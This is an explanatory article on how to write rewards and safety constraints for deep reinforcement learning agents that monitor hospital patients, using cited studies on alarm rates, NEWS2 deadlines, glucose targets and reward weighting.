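# Reward design and safety constraints for deep reinforcement learning in patient monitoring

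## What a monitoring agent does and what its mistakes cost

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each step. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, so the agent can work from messy inputs such as several hours of vital signs. Hospital monitoring seems well suited to this method because readings arrive every minute, someone has to decide repeatedly whether to act on them, and the results of a decision may take hours to appear. But a patient can die if nobody notices a deterioration, and nurses who keep answering false alarms tend to respond more slowly. Designers steer an agent mainly by writing its reward and setting constraints, which are conditions an acceptable agent must meet however much reward it collects. Researchers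 have so far tried few reinforcement learning agents on patient monitoring itself, and much of what they know comes from insulin dosing, sepsis treatment and simulated clinical decisions.

### One ward patient

A hypothetical patient is on an ordinary ward two days after bowel surgery, wearing a chest patch and a finger sensor that report once a minute. The heart rate is 78 beats a minute, the breathing rate is 16 breaths a minute, and the oxygen saturation (the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen) is 93%. *Prognostic Value of Traditional and Optimised Vital Sign Thresholds* (Aagaard, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same values as the medians for its continuously monitored patients, so these readings are typical of a monitored patient.

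The state is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next. The agent never has all of it. A slow bleed in the abdomen belongs to the state, but the agent has only three numbers and their history, which is why designers usually feed it the past few hours and not just the latest minute. An action is whatever the agent can do at a step: wait, order a blood pressure reading, raise an alarm. The reward might be −1 for a false alarm, −100 for a missed deterioration and zero for a quiet minute. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, here the hospital stay, with later rewards counted for less:

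$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. It applies once per step, so its effect depends on the length of a step. At $\gamma = 0.95$ with half-hour steps, a reward one hour away keeps 90% of its value. With one-minute steps, it keeps less than 5%. If a designer copies $\gamma$ from the half-hour system to the one-minute system, the agent will give almost no weight to anything more than an hour away.

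A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. The value function $V(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ if the agent follows a given policy from there on, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect if it first takes action $a$. For the best possible policy (marked with a star) the two fit together like this, where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$:

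$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')$$

The first term is the action's immediate reward, and the second is its effect on future rewards. Whether monitoring needs reinforcement learning at all depends on the second term.

A deep Q-network estimates $Q$ with a neural network. The network takes in the patient's readings and outputs an estimate for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the network values waiting at −2.0 for the ward patient. The agent waits and receives a reward of 0, but a minute later the saturation has fallen and the highest estimate is −3.0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate for waiting should have been 0 + 0.99 × (−3.0) = −2.97, so training lowers it towards that value. Over many such steps, bad outcomes lower the estimates for the decisions that preceded them. The method normally includes a replay memory,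 which stores past steps so that the network can train on random batches of them and new data do not overwrite what it learned earlier. The agent also normally explores by acting at random with some small probability, because otherwise it would never learn the rewards of the actions it neglects.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without ranking the actions. The network outputs a probability for each action, such as 0.95 for waiting and 0.05 for an alarm, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. After the episode, training compares the return $G_t$ that followed each action with the return $V(s_t)$ that a second network, the critic, had predicted at that point. An action becomes more probable in that state if the return was higher than predicted, and less probable if it was lower. Each training step changes the policy network's weights $\theta$ in proportion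 to $(G_t - V(s_t))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. These methods suit actions on a continuous scale, such as a dose, but the standard versions need new episodes from the current policy after every update, whereas a deep Q-network can reuse old ones.

### Missed events and false alarms

A missed event is a real deterioration for which the agent gave no alarm within an agreed time. A false alarm is an alarm given when there was no deterioration. Sensitivity is the share of real deteriorations for which the agent gave an alarm in time, and positive predictive value is the share of alarms that corresponded to a real deterioration.

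On real wards, these numbers are lopsided. *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* (Peelen, Eddahchouri and colleagues, 2023) compared warnings from an early-warning score, based on periodic readings that nurses had checked, with warnings from a commercial index computed every minute from a wearable monitor. The study covered 1,529 admissions to two Dutch wards. The events were 106 escalations of care, meaning a rapid-response call, an unplanned transfer to intensive care, emergency surgery or death.

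| | Periodic score | Minute-by-minute index |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations with a warning | 54 of 106 | 58 of 106 |
| Sensitivity | 51% | 55% |
| False warnings | 1,072 of 1,126 | 8,726 of 8,784 |
| Positive predictive value | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Warnings per patient per day | 0.13 | 0.99 |

Computing the index every minute caught four more events but produced 7,654 more false warnings. If all 60 beds on the two wards had been full, staff would have received about 60 warnings a day, with one warning every two and a half days preceding an escalation. Much of the problem is that events are rare, so even a modest error rate over thousands of uneventful hours produces far more false warnings than the few dozen true ones.

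The 0.7% probably makes the index look worse than it is. Peelen and colleagues modelled the warnings afterwards from records, so nobody on the ward heard them, and "false" means only that no escalation followed. If a nurse had already noticed the same dip, given oxygen and kept the patient out of intensive care, the warning would count as false. In a later analysis of the same wards, *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration*, Peelen, Eddahchouri and colleagues (2025) point out that a good prediction can lead staff to prevent the event it predicted, and they propose counting clinical actions by staff as an outcome alongside escalations.

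False alarms affect staff first. Definitions of alarm fatigue vary, but they all describe people who hear too many alarms, become desensitised, and respond late or not at all. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, cite estimates that 72% to 99% of monitor alarms in intensive care need no action or have no clinical relevance, with newer syntheses reporting up to 94%. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* gives a figure of about 820 device alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care units, or one every 105 seconds. Ward wearables produce fewer alerts, but many have nothing to do with the patient. In one study that Dong and Yang (2026) review in *From perception to response*, 878 of 972 alerts were technical, and reviewers judged only 33 of the remaining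 94 to be true.

Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) caution in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* that nobody yet knows whether fewer useless alarms mean less alarm fatigue. A validated questionnaire for measuring alarm fatigue had only recently appeared when they wrote, and no trial of a remedy had used it.

The usual saturation limit of 92% is just below the ward patient's 93%. In *Vital signs during complication-free recovery after major surgery*, Guldager, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026) found that the longest unbroken spell below 92% lasted a median of 58 minutes in 277 patients who recovered without any complication, and 40 minutes in patients who had complications. So a low saturation, even a fairly long one, is weak evidence of a complication by itself. Aagaard and colleagues also found that standard single-sign limits on heart rate, breathing and saturation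 predicted serious adverse events over the next 30 days no better than chance. Limits tuned to a particular kind of event did better. A heart rate above 104 for at least 36 minutes separated patients heading for respiratory trouble from the rest fairly well, though there were few events and the limit was tested on the same data that had suggested it. There is clearly room for a better method than a fixed limit, but it could be an ordinary prediction model rather than reinforcement learning.

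### Alarms, measurements and treatment

An agent on a ward could do three quite different jobs: raise alarms, choose what to measure, or adjust treatment.

Shaik, Tao and colleagues (2023) built an early example of the first in *Adaptive Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Timely Healthcare Interventions*. They trained three deep Q-networks, one each for heart rate, breathing rate and temperature. Each agent observed its own vital sign and chose one of five alert levels, from no call to the most urgent emergency team. The reward came from a published early-warning table that sorts readings into bands. An agent earned 10 points for choosing the level that matched the band and lost between 1 and 4 points for any other level. For a heart rate of 139, for instance, only a level 3 alert earned the 10 points.

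On wearable-sensor recordings of people doing various activities, not ward patients, the heart-rate agent scored 48,354 points in its tenth episode, against 32,985 for the best rival method. Shaik and colleagues report only points, not the number of missed events or false alarms. Those numbers are hard to infer from the score because the agent loses 4 points both for staying silent when a reading is in the most dangerous band and for calling the top team for a normal reading, two errors that few clinicians would consider equally serious.

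The recordings were fixed in advance, so no alert could change the next reading. The second term in the equation for $Q^*$ is therefore the same for every action, and the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. Anyone who looked up that action in the early-warning table would earn +10 at every step. Shaik and colleagues tuned the discount factor and found different best values for different vital signs. But no discount factor can change which alert is right in this set-up, so the differences can only reflect how training went.

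Choosing measurements is a better fit, since a test changes what the agent knows afterwards. Chang, Mai and Goldenberg (2019), in *Dynamic Measurement Scheduling for Event Forecasting Using Deep RL*, first trained a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the past, to forecast death within 24 hours from intensive care records. Their agent observed that summary plus the list of tests it had already picked in the current half-hour. Its action was to add one more of 39 measurements or to stop. Picking them one at a time matters, because 39 measurements allow some 550 billion different combinations and no network could usefully score them all. The reward for each pick was the shift in the forecast towards the true outcome, minus a fixed charge per measurement:

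$$r = g - \lambda c$$

Here $g$ is the shift, $c$ is 1 for any measurement and 0 for stopping, and $\lambda$ sets how much a test must reveal to be worth ordering.

The agent needed 31% fewer measurements than the physicians had ordered for the same total gain. That figure is an estimate from old records. At every half-hour, the evaluation put the agent back into the history that the physicians' own tests had produced, so it adds up single-step gains and doesn't show how the agent would fare after skipping tests itself for several hours. The reward also measures usefulness to one forecasting model, which is not the same as usefulness to the patient. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might learn to exploit that model's quirks.

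Most of the research has been on agents that adjust treatment. Chang and colleagues list agents from 2017 and 2018 that manage sepsis drugs, sedation and ventilator support, and blood sugar. A dose given now changes the patient's blood pressure an hour later, which changes what the next dose should be. Adjusting treatment is therefore clearly a problem of decisions over time, though there are doubts about whether an agent can learn to do it safely.

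### When reinforcement learning is worth using

If an alarm changes neither what happens next nor what the agent observes next, a risk predictor with a threshold does the same job. Say a missed event costs $M$, a false alarm costs $F$, and the predictor puts the probability of deterioration at $p$. Silence then costs $pM$ on average and an alarm costs $(1-p)F$, so the alarm is the cheaper choice whenever

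$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is just under 1%. Ordinary supervised learning on records with known outcomes can supply $p$, and the hospital can change the threshold without retraining the model. Developers of hospital early-warning systems already work this way. In *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, for example, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the firm AITRICS, choose the alarm cutoff based on the workload that staff can bear.

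On a real ward, alarms do have later effects. A nurse who comes to the bedside may give oxygen and change the patient's course. And if the tenth false alarm of a shift slows the response to the eleventh, every alarm uses up attention that another patient may need, and the right threshold depends on earlier alarms. An agent could in principle learn to account for this, but it lacks data on the nurses. Dong and Yang describe one trial in which 28% of the monitored patients had an alert with no documented response. Because the link between alarm counts and fatigue is still unmeasured, an agent trained today to spare attention would mostly learn its designers' guess about how attention wears out.

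Tamizholi, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning of Adaptive Control Policies for Remote Patient Monitoring*, treat a case where the later effect is explicit. A patient at home has a health level $h$ on a ladder whose bottom rung is critical. In each period the service picks ordinary or intensive monitoring, at cost $C_o$ or $C_i$, and the patient then moves up a rung with probability $\lambda_o$ or $\lambda_i$ and otherwise down. Intensive monitoring includes the earlier treatment that it makes possible, so $\lambda_i$ is the larger. $V$ here stands for expected future cost, so lower is better. Below the top rung, their equations rearrange to a simple test, and intensive monitoring is worth it when

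$$C_i - C_o < \gamma\,(\lambda_i - \lambda_o)\,\bigl[V(h-1) - V(h+1)\bigr]$$

The left side is the extra burden of close watching. The right side is how much close watching improves the patient's odds, multiplied by the difference in value between moving up a rung and moving down one. If close watching didn't change the odds, the right side would be zero and the less burdensome option would always be better.

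Tamizholi and colleagues prove that the best policy is again a threshold, with intensive monitoring at or below some health level, provided there are enough health levels and the discounting is steep enough. A risk predictor would give a rule of the same form, but where the threshold falls depends on how much closer monitoring helps, and a risk score alone does not contain that information. Their evidence comes only from simulation. Their reinforcement learning algorithm uses no deep network; it estimates two probabilities and two costs and solves for the threshold directly. A neural network becomes useful when a single health scale can no longer describe the patient's condition, as with a septic patient whose blood pressure, kidney function and fluid balance all respond to the same dose.

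## Turning clinical limits into numbers

A surgeon might ask that the agent never let a patient deteriorate unnoticed. Before anyone can train or test an agent on that request, someone has to decide which readings count as deterioration, how long they must last and how soon an alarm must follow. These decisions come before the reward, because the reward is supposed to enforce the limits they set.

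### From a hazard to an event

The work starts with a list of hazards, or ways the agent could contribute to harm, and the people who look after the patients have to help write it. For the ward patient recovering from bowel surgery, the list might include a slow bleed that sets off no alarm, a run of false alarms that keeps a nurse from another patient, and a finger sensor that slips off at night. The list can be short. Festor and colleagues used only four hazards for an agent that doses fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis.

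Each hazard then becomes an event with a signal, a level, a duration and a time window. For example, a program can check whether oxygen saturation stayed below 88% for 10 minutes and whether an alarm followed within the next 5, whereas "desaturation" alone is too vague to count.

The minimum duration used to define an episode can change the count considerably. Koutroukas, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the impact of different definitions of level 1 and level 2*, analysed ten weeks of glucose sensor data from 599 people on insulin. When they counted a spell below 54 mg/dL as an episode after 15 minutes instead of 20, the weekly count rose from 1.08 to 1.37, or 27%. An agent held to the 15-minute definition would therefore have about a quarter more events to detect or miss in the same patients.

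Records of uneventful recoveries can help in choosing how long to wait before sounding an alarm. Among the patients Guldager and colleagues followed who had no complications, the longest spell below 88% saturation lasted a median of 9 minutes. It exceeded 31 minutes in a quarter of them and 115 minutes in one in twenty. An alarm set to sound after 9 minutes would therefore have sounded at least once for about half of these patients. These figures cover only false alarms. Patients with complications had the same 9-minute median, and Guldager and colleagues caution against assuming that a short spell is safe for any particular patient.

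The time window determines which alarms are matched to which events. *Detecting Patient Deterioration Early Using Continuous Heart rate and Respiratory rate Measurements* counted an alarm as true if it fell within four hours of an event in the patient's record, a window chosen partly because nurses made six checks a day. A different window would have changed the numbers of true and false alarms. *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* (Muralitharan, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 24 warning models whose target events ranged from cardiac arrest within 24 hours to death from sepsis within 30 days. The models' accuracy scores ranged from 0.57, barely better than guessing, to 0.97, but the scores are a poor guide to which model is best because the targets differed so much.

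The next number to set is the tolerated rate, which needs a denominator. The index that Peelen and colleagues tested gave a bearable number of warnings per patient, but almost all of them were false. Limiting false alarms per patient-day protects nurses' time, while limiting the share of alarms that are false protects their trust in the alarm. An agent that gives one alarm a month, always false, would meet the first limit but not the second.

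Sensors often fail, so designers also have to decide what happens when they do. Aagaard and colleagues could use the saturation readings of only 761 of their 1,492 patients. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) separates two cases for staff who measure vital signs by hand. If the ward lacks the equipment, staff still calculate the score, mark it as incomplete and may respond at a lower threshold. If they have the equipment but cannot get a reading, they should respond immediately, presumably because a device that can't detect a pulse may be attached to a patient whose circulation is failing.

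A wearable can't follow the second rule literally, because so many of its alerts are technical that an emergency response to each would overwhelm the staff. A workable version might send a nurse a low-priority alert after a few minutes without data, or a more urgent one if the last readings were already abnormal. The agent should never treat a missing reading as normal.

The last step is to record who approved each number. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, asks developers to document who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules must never be broken.

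### Limits on actions, patients and errors

Some clinical limits apply to the agent's actions. *Managing suspected sepsis*, a guideline from NICE, England's national guidance body, recommends an initial 250 ml of intravenous fluid, then further 250 ml doses up to 1,000 ml in total. If the patient has not improved enough by then, staff should get advice from a senior clinician. An agent that gives fluids could have the same limits per dose and in total. Other limits apply to the patient's condition, such as the time spent with low glucose, or to the agent's errors, such as the share of events it misses.

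Meeting one of these does not ensure the others. An insulin agent can keep every dose under the maximum and still drive glucose too low if the patient skips dinner or several permitted doses overlap. An agent can raise an alarm for every episode of low glucose, but the patient may stay low all night if nobody responds. A patient may also have a safe week only because a nurse caught what the agent missed.

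A patient can meet one limit but miss another, even when both are of the same kind, as results from commercial insulin pumps show. These pumps adjust insulin automatically with conventional control methods, not reinforcement learning. In *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*, 72.5% of users kept their glucose in the target range for more than 70% of the time, but only 40% also met the limits on time above and below it. In *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics*, by contrast, 85% met the limit on low glucose, but only 35% reached the target for time in range.

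Designers also need to know how strictly each limit binds: whether the agent may never break it, must meet it on average, or may trade it against other goals. They can guarantee that the agent never breaks a rule only if it can check the rule before acting, as with a dose cap or "raise an alarm whenever the score reaches 7". They can't guarantee that glucose never falls below 54, because meals and exercise also affect it, so they have to rewrite that rule as a limit on an average or a probability. Zhao warns that an average may be too weak a safeguard when a rare violation is severe, and that a large negative reward is not enough to enforce a hard exclusion. Quieter nights and fewer blood tests are usually preferences, which the agent may give up when safety requires it.

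### Glucose targets in minutes

Glucose is a good example because an international panel has already agreed on numerical targets. *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* (Battelino, Danne and colleagues, 2019) recommends that most adults with diabetes spend less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L). The American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards keep both figures and also suggest individual targets based on age and frailty, according to Diabetes on the Net's *Factsheet ADA standards 2026*.

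A day has 1,440 minutes, so the limits of 4% of the day below 70 mg/dL and 1% below 54 mg/dL equal 57.6 and 14.4 minutes. Time below 54 counts toward both limits. For older or high-risk patients, the panel allows less than 1% below 70, which lowers that limit from 57.6 minutes to 14.4.

The panel also advised clinicians to bring time below range down to its target before working on time in range or time above range. For an agent, the limit on time below range becomes a constraint, and time in range becomes the objective.

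However, the percentages are averages, which the panel recommends calculating over 14 days. Suppose one patient spends 14 minutes below 54 every day, while another spends 196 minutes below 54 in a single night and none on the other thirteen days. Both have spent 0.97% of the two weeks (196 of 20,160 minutes) below 54, so both meet the limit. Counting episodes of at least 15 minutes would distinguish the two patients, but it would miss all of the first patient's daily lows.

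Averaging over patients hides even more. If 96 patients in 100 never go below 54 and the other four spend nearly six hours a day there, the group average is still under 1%. Missing data can also hide an episode. The panel asks for readings from 70% of the 14 days, so a report can meet that standard with four days missing. And if a designer averages the readings into bins of several hours before training, a short severe low may not show up in the data the agent receives.

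One remedy is to limit the longest episode as well as the total. If $g_t$ is the glucose reading at minute $t$, $T$ is the number of minutes with a valid reading, and $L_{54}$ is the longest unbroken spell below 54 in minutes, the pair of limits for each patient might be:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[g_t<54] < 0.01 \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{54}\le 30$$

$\mathbf{1}[g_t<54]$ equals 1 when glucose is below 54 and 0 otherwise. The limit of 30 is only an example, and clinicians would have to choose the real one. Since no agent can guarantee that the limit will always be met, they would also have to decide how often it may be broken, for instance in one patient-week out of a hundred. Koutroukas and colleagues recommend reporting the number of episodes as well as the total time, because many short lows may be worse for quality of life, while one long low may be worse for the heart.

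Battelino and colleagues write that no long-term trials had tied sensor measures to clinical outcomes, and that for type 1 diabetes the targets partly reflect what automated pumps could achieve. The 4% and 1% limits are therefore not measured boundaries between safe and unsafe. An agent that only just meets them has reached a reasonable standard of care, but has not necessarily kept its patients out of danger.

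### An early-warning score as an alarm and a deadline

NEWS2, the National Early Warning Score, is the nearest thing Britain has to an agreed standard for a ward agent. The Royal College of Physicians lists the 2017 version as the latest on its page *The National Early Warning Score*. The score gives up to 3 points for each of six signs, with more points for readings further from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient is on extra oxygen.

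The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) sets out who should respond at each score, and the 2020 guidance adds deadlines. Together they translate into requirements for an agent:

| NEWS2 score | Alarm the agent must raise | Clinician's assessment due | Minimum observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4, no sign scoring 3 | None | No deadline | Every 12 hours at 0, every 4–6 hours at 1–4 |
| 3 points for a single sign | To the ward's medical team | Hospital decides | Hourly |
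| 5–6 | Urgent | Within 60 minutes | Hourly |
| 7 or more | Emergency | Within 30 minutes | Every 30 minutes at first |

The ward patient's heart rate of 78 and breathing rate of 16 each score 0 on the Royal College of Physicians scale, and a saturation of 93% scores 2. If the heart rate rises overnight to 112 and the breathing rate to 22, each scores 2, which brings the total to 6, and a clinician must come within an hour. But the patch and finger sensor don't measure blood pressure. If a cuff reading showed a systolic pressure of 98, the total would be 8 and the deadline 30 minutes. An agent that works from an incomplete score therefore needs another rule, such as ordering the missing measurements as soon as the partial score reaches 3 or 4.

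Clinicians have to meet these deadlines, so any time the agent takes before alerting them leaves them less time to act. Dong and Yang describe a system that waited until a reading had been abnormal for at least 14 minutes before alerting anyone. That cuts false alarms, but it could use up nearly half of a 30-minute deadline. Designers also have to decide when the clock starts. NICE wants patients with suspected infection and a score of 7 or more to get antibiotics within an hour of staff calculating the score. An agent that recalculates the score every minute would start the clock far earlier than a nurse who does so every four hours, sometimes because of a single odd reading.

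The 60- and 30-minute deadlines apply to a score that is new for the patient, and clinicians may set a different threshold for someone whose readings are always abnormal. So the agent has to store each patient's threshold and the alarms it has already given. The score also misses some hazards. A patient gets the same 2 points for a little extra oxygen as for a lot, and for patients with COVID-19 the Royal College of Physicians tells staff to call a clinician after any increase in oxygen needs, whatever the score. The agent would need a separate event for such an increase.

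### When clinicians disagree on the number

Clinicians often read the same data differently. *Interpretation of continuously measured vital signs data of COVID-19 patients* (van Goor, Breteler and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement among nurses and physicians who looked at identical continuous recordings, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their agreement was 0.41 on the patient's state and 0.37 on whether to act.

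Hospitals' written policies differ too. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* (Osher and Kost, 2026) identifies 73 US hospitals that list a bedside glucose level at which staff must urgently notify a clinician. The levels ranged from 40 to 70 mg/dL, with a median of 50. Of these hospitals, 51 set theirs below 54, the level the consensus panel wants patients to stay above for 99% of the time.

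Some of the variation is deliberate. *Research and clinical implications of emerging evidence* describes a large hospital that set its ward saturation alarms at about 80%, far below the 90% common in closely watched settings, to spare staff alarms about patients in no immediate danger. In *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management*, intensive care staff wanted different alarm thresholds depending on why the patient was deteriorating. The designer should therefore record a separate limit for each setting or cause, because an average would not suit any of them.

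Where a real difference of opinion remains, the record can hold a range and a working value. The entries below are invented, for an agent that watches patients on insulin overnight:

| Item | Working value | Range clinicians gave |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Sensor glucose below 54 mg/dL | 50–60 mg/dL |
| Duration | 15 minutes | 15–20 minutes |
| Alarm due | Within 5 minutes after that | 2–10 minutes |
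| Tolerated misses | 1 in 50 episodes, counted over all patients each quarter | 1 in 100 to 1 in 20 |
| No sensor reading | Technical alert after 20 minutes | 10–30 minutes |
| Approved by | Diabetes consultant and senior night nurse, with date | Night nurse preferred 60 mg/dL |

The range is useful because small differences in a limit can have large effects. In *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, lowering a saturation alarm from 90% to 88% and lengthening its delay from 15 to 25 seconds cut the alarm rate by 62% in old recordings from 962 patients. A designer can run the agent at both ends of each range and count the alarms and missed events. The clinicians can leave their disagreement unresolved if the counts barely change, but a large change means they need to settle the number before anyone builds a reward around it.

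## Writing the reward: terms, weights and timing

Once clinicians have agreed what counts as an event and how soon an alarm must follow, the designer has to assign points to each outcome. These points determine how the policy trades one outcome against another. If the penalty is 500 points for a missed emergency and 10 for a needless escalation, the best policy makes up to 50 needless escalations to avoid one miss. The designer can work out this number before training starts.

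### The terms of an alarm reward

*Optimizing Patient Monitoring with Reinforcement Learning Based Context-Aware Healthcare Formalism* (Haque, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) gives a full set of reward terms for an agent that monitors elderly or bedridden patients. The agent receives the patient's heart rate, heart rhythm, temperature and oxygen saturation, plus the number of alerts it has already sent. Its actions include waiting, notifying a caretaker, alerting a doctor and sending an ambulance.

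| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Timely rescue in an emergency | +200 |
| Missed emergency | −500 |
| Unnecessary escalation | −10 |
| Each alert | −2 |
| Faster response | +5 |
| Each step the patient stays stable | +1 |

The 2-point penalty applies to every alert, true or false, so the agent loses 10 points if it alerts a caretaker five times to the same emergency. "Timely" and "faster" still need definitions, which should come from the deadlines clinicians have already set. An agent that could also order tests would need a reward term for the information those tests provide, like the one in Chang and colleagues' measurement agent.

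If the agent could prevent emergencies, the rescue bonus would give it a reason not to. A patient who never deteriorates earns the agent 1 point a step, which adds up to at most 50 points at a discount factor of 0.98, while a patient who deteriorates and is rescued earns it 200. A designer can remove this incentive by giving 0 for a rescue and −700 for a miss. This keeps the 700-point gap between the two outcomes, which is all that matters once an emergency is under way.

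### The alarm threshold in the weights

To see what the weights ask for, take a single decision and leave out the last two terms. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient is having an emergency, and suppose that an alarm always leads to a timely rescue and silence always leads to a miss. The expected rewards are:

$$\text{alarm: } 200p - 10(1-p) - 2 = 210p - 12 \qquad\qquad \text{silence: } -500p$$

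The alarm is the better choice when $710p > 12$, which means a risk above about 1.7%. This is the rule $p > F/(F+M)$ again, with a penalty of $F = 12$ for a false alarm and $M = 698$ for a miss. At exactly that risk, the agent would make about 58 needless escalations for each real emergency. Its overall ratio would be lower, because it also alarms for patients at much higher risk.

Clinicians can judge a figure like 58 far more easily than −500. In Peelen and colleagues' study, the periodic score gave about 20 false warnings for each true one. If staff said that 20 was their limit even for the least certain alarms, the designer could raise the penalty for a needless escalation from 10 points to about 33. Multiplying every term by ten would not change the best policy, since only the ratios between terms matter.

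### Harm that arrives late

The calculation above assumes that the rescue or the miss follows at once. In practice the agent may have to decide an hour before the patient collapses, and discounting shrinks whatever comes later. Haque and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.98. A penalty of 500 points that lies 60 steps ahead then counts as

$$-500 \times 0.98^{60} \approx -149$$

Even at 0.99, the top of the range they give, it would count as only −274.

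The alert and the needless escalation still carry their full 12-point penalty, because they come immediately. If the rescue and the miss both lie 60 steps ahead, the 700-point gap between them shrinks to 208, and the alarm threshold rises from 1.7% to 5.5%. At the margin, the threshold now allows only 17 needless escalations per emergency, although the weights are unchanged. With one-minute steps, the threshold is therefore highest for slow deteriorations, where an early warning gives staff the most time.

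A discount factor of 0.999 would largely solve this, because the penalty would count as −471. The designer can also apply the penalty at the last point when an alarm would still have been in time. This is possible with a simulator or old records, where the designer already knows how each episode ends.

### A 5% miss rate with a good score

Haque and colleagues simulated 100,000 patient episodes and kept 40,000 for testing. They compared a set of fixed rules, a deep Q-network alone, and a deep Q-network with rules that could override it in an emergency.

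| | Rules only | Network only | Network with rule overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies detected | 99.98% | 95.14% | 99.99% |
| False-positive rate, as printed | 1.85% | 0.15% | 0.22% |
| Alerts per episode | 5.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Average response time | 2.1 s | 1.6 s | 1.8 s |
| Average total reward | −42.5 | +85.1 | +92.3 |

Without overrides, the network missed about one emergency in 20, which no ward would accept, yet it scored only 7 points less than the version with overrides. Emergencies made up a tenth of the test episodes, so it missed one in about 200 episodes. Each miss turned +200 into −500, a loss of 700 points, or an average of 3.5 points per episode. The network's score had a standard deviation of 12.4, so a designer who looked only at the total reward could easily overlook the misses.

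The threshold helps explain why training put so little pressure on the network to learn the warning signs of an emergency. Only about 0.5% of the episodes in which it stayed silent were emergencies, well below the 1.7% at which an alarm increases the expected reward. Unless the network could pick out the riskier episodes, silence was the right choice under this reward. The overrides caught nearly all of these emergencies with few extra false alarms, so the data contained warning signs that the network had not learned to use. Learning to use them would have raised its reward by only 3.5 points per episode.

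Some of the published numbers need correcting. The version with overrides had 8 false positives among 36,007 episodes without an emergency, which is a rate of 0.022%, not the published 0.22%. Haque and colleagues also used all 40,000 episodes to calculate the confidence interval for its sensitivity, which put the lower end at 99.98%. Sensitivity depends only on the 3,993 emergencies, of which it missed one, so the lower end should be near 99.86%. The fixed rules' score of −42.5 is also hard to explain. The rules sent 3.7 more alerts per episode than the network with overrides, but even if every extra alert was also a needless escalation, that would explain only about 44 of the 135 points between their scores.

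The simulator is a larger source of doubt, because fixed rules detected 99.98% of its emergencies, whereas the methods Peelen and colleagues compared on real wards missed nearly half of the escalations. The simulated emergencies are probably easier to detect because they appear in the same few signs that the rules check. Haque and colleagues also ran a formal check with PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events in a mathematical model. It calculated a 0.0015% chance of a missed emergency with overrides and 4.8% without. These figures apply only to patients who deteriorate as the model assumes.

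### Rewards at the end of the stay or at every step

An alarm agent usually gets feedback within hours on whether its decision was correct. For an agent that adjusts treatment, the most important outcome may be whether the patient leaves hospital alive. The simplest reward is then zero at every step until the last, which gives a fixed bonus for survival or a penalty for death.

A single reward for survival, given at the end, measures an important outcome but gives the agent very little to learn from. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) use up to 72 hours of records per patient with one decision every four hours, so a single final reward would have to account for as many as 18 decisions. The reward is also noisy because, as Xu, Habib and colleagues point out in *MEDR* (2026), a robust patient may survive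 poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment.

A step-by-step reward, for instance one that subtracts the patient's early-warning score, gives the agent feedback sooner, so it learns faster. But the agent learns to improve the score, which is only a proxy for the patient's recovery.

Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, trained two agents to set hourly doses of painkillers and sedatives, using records of 47,144 intensive care stays. One agent lost points only for reported pain. The other also lost points if the patient had died by 30 days after discharge, and the penalty for a death was ten times that for the worst possible pain throughout the stay. They compared each agent's doses with those clinicians had given, since neither agent treated patients. Patients died slightly more often when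 their doses were closer to the pain-only agent's choices (a correlation of 0.12), but died less often (−0.32) and reported less pain when their doses were closer to the other agent's.

The pain-only agent's doses resembled those that clinicians gave to patients with more chronic illnesses, who are more likely to die whatever dose they get, so the findings don't show that its doses kill people. Romero-Hernández and Camara call the findings preliminary and observational. Still, the two agents had the same data and differed only in the reward, yet one chose more opioids for patients with many illnesses and the other chose fewer.

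Designers often combine the two kinds of reward, and their relative weight matters a great deal. The ventilator reward in *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model* subtracts 300 points if the patient dies in intensive care within 72 hours, and adds 3 points at each step where the PF ratio, which compares the oxygen in the blood with the oxygen supplied, is above 300. The experiments multiplied the step-by-step part by weights from 0.25 to 8. Ignoring discounting, it takes 400 good steps to make up for an early death at the lowest weight, but only 13 at the highest.

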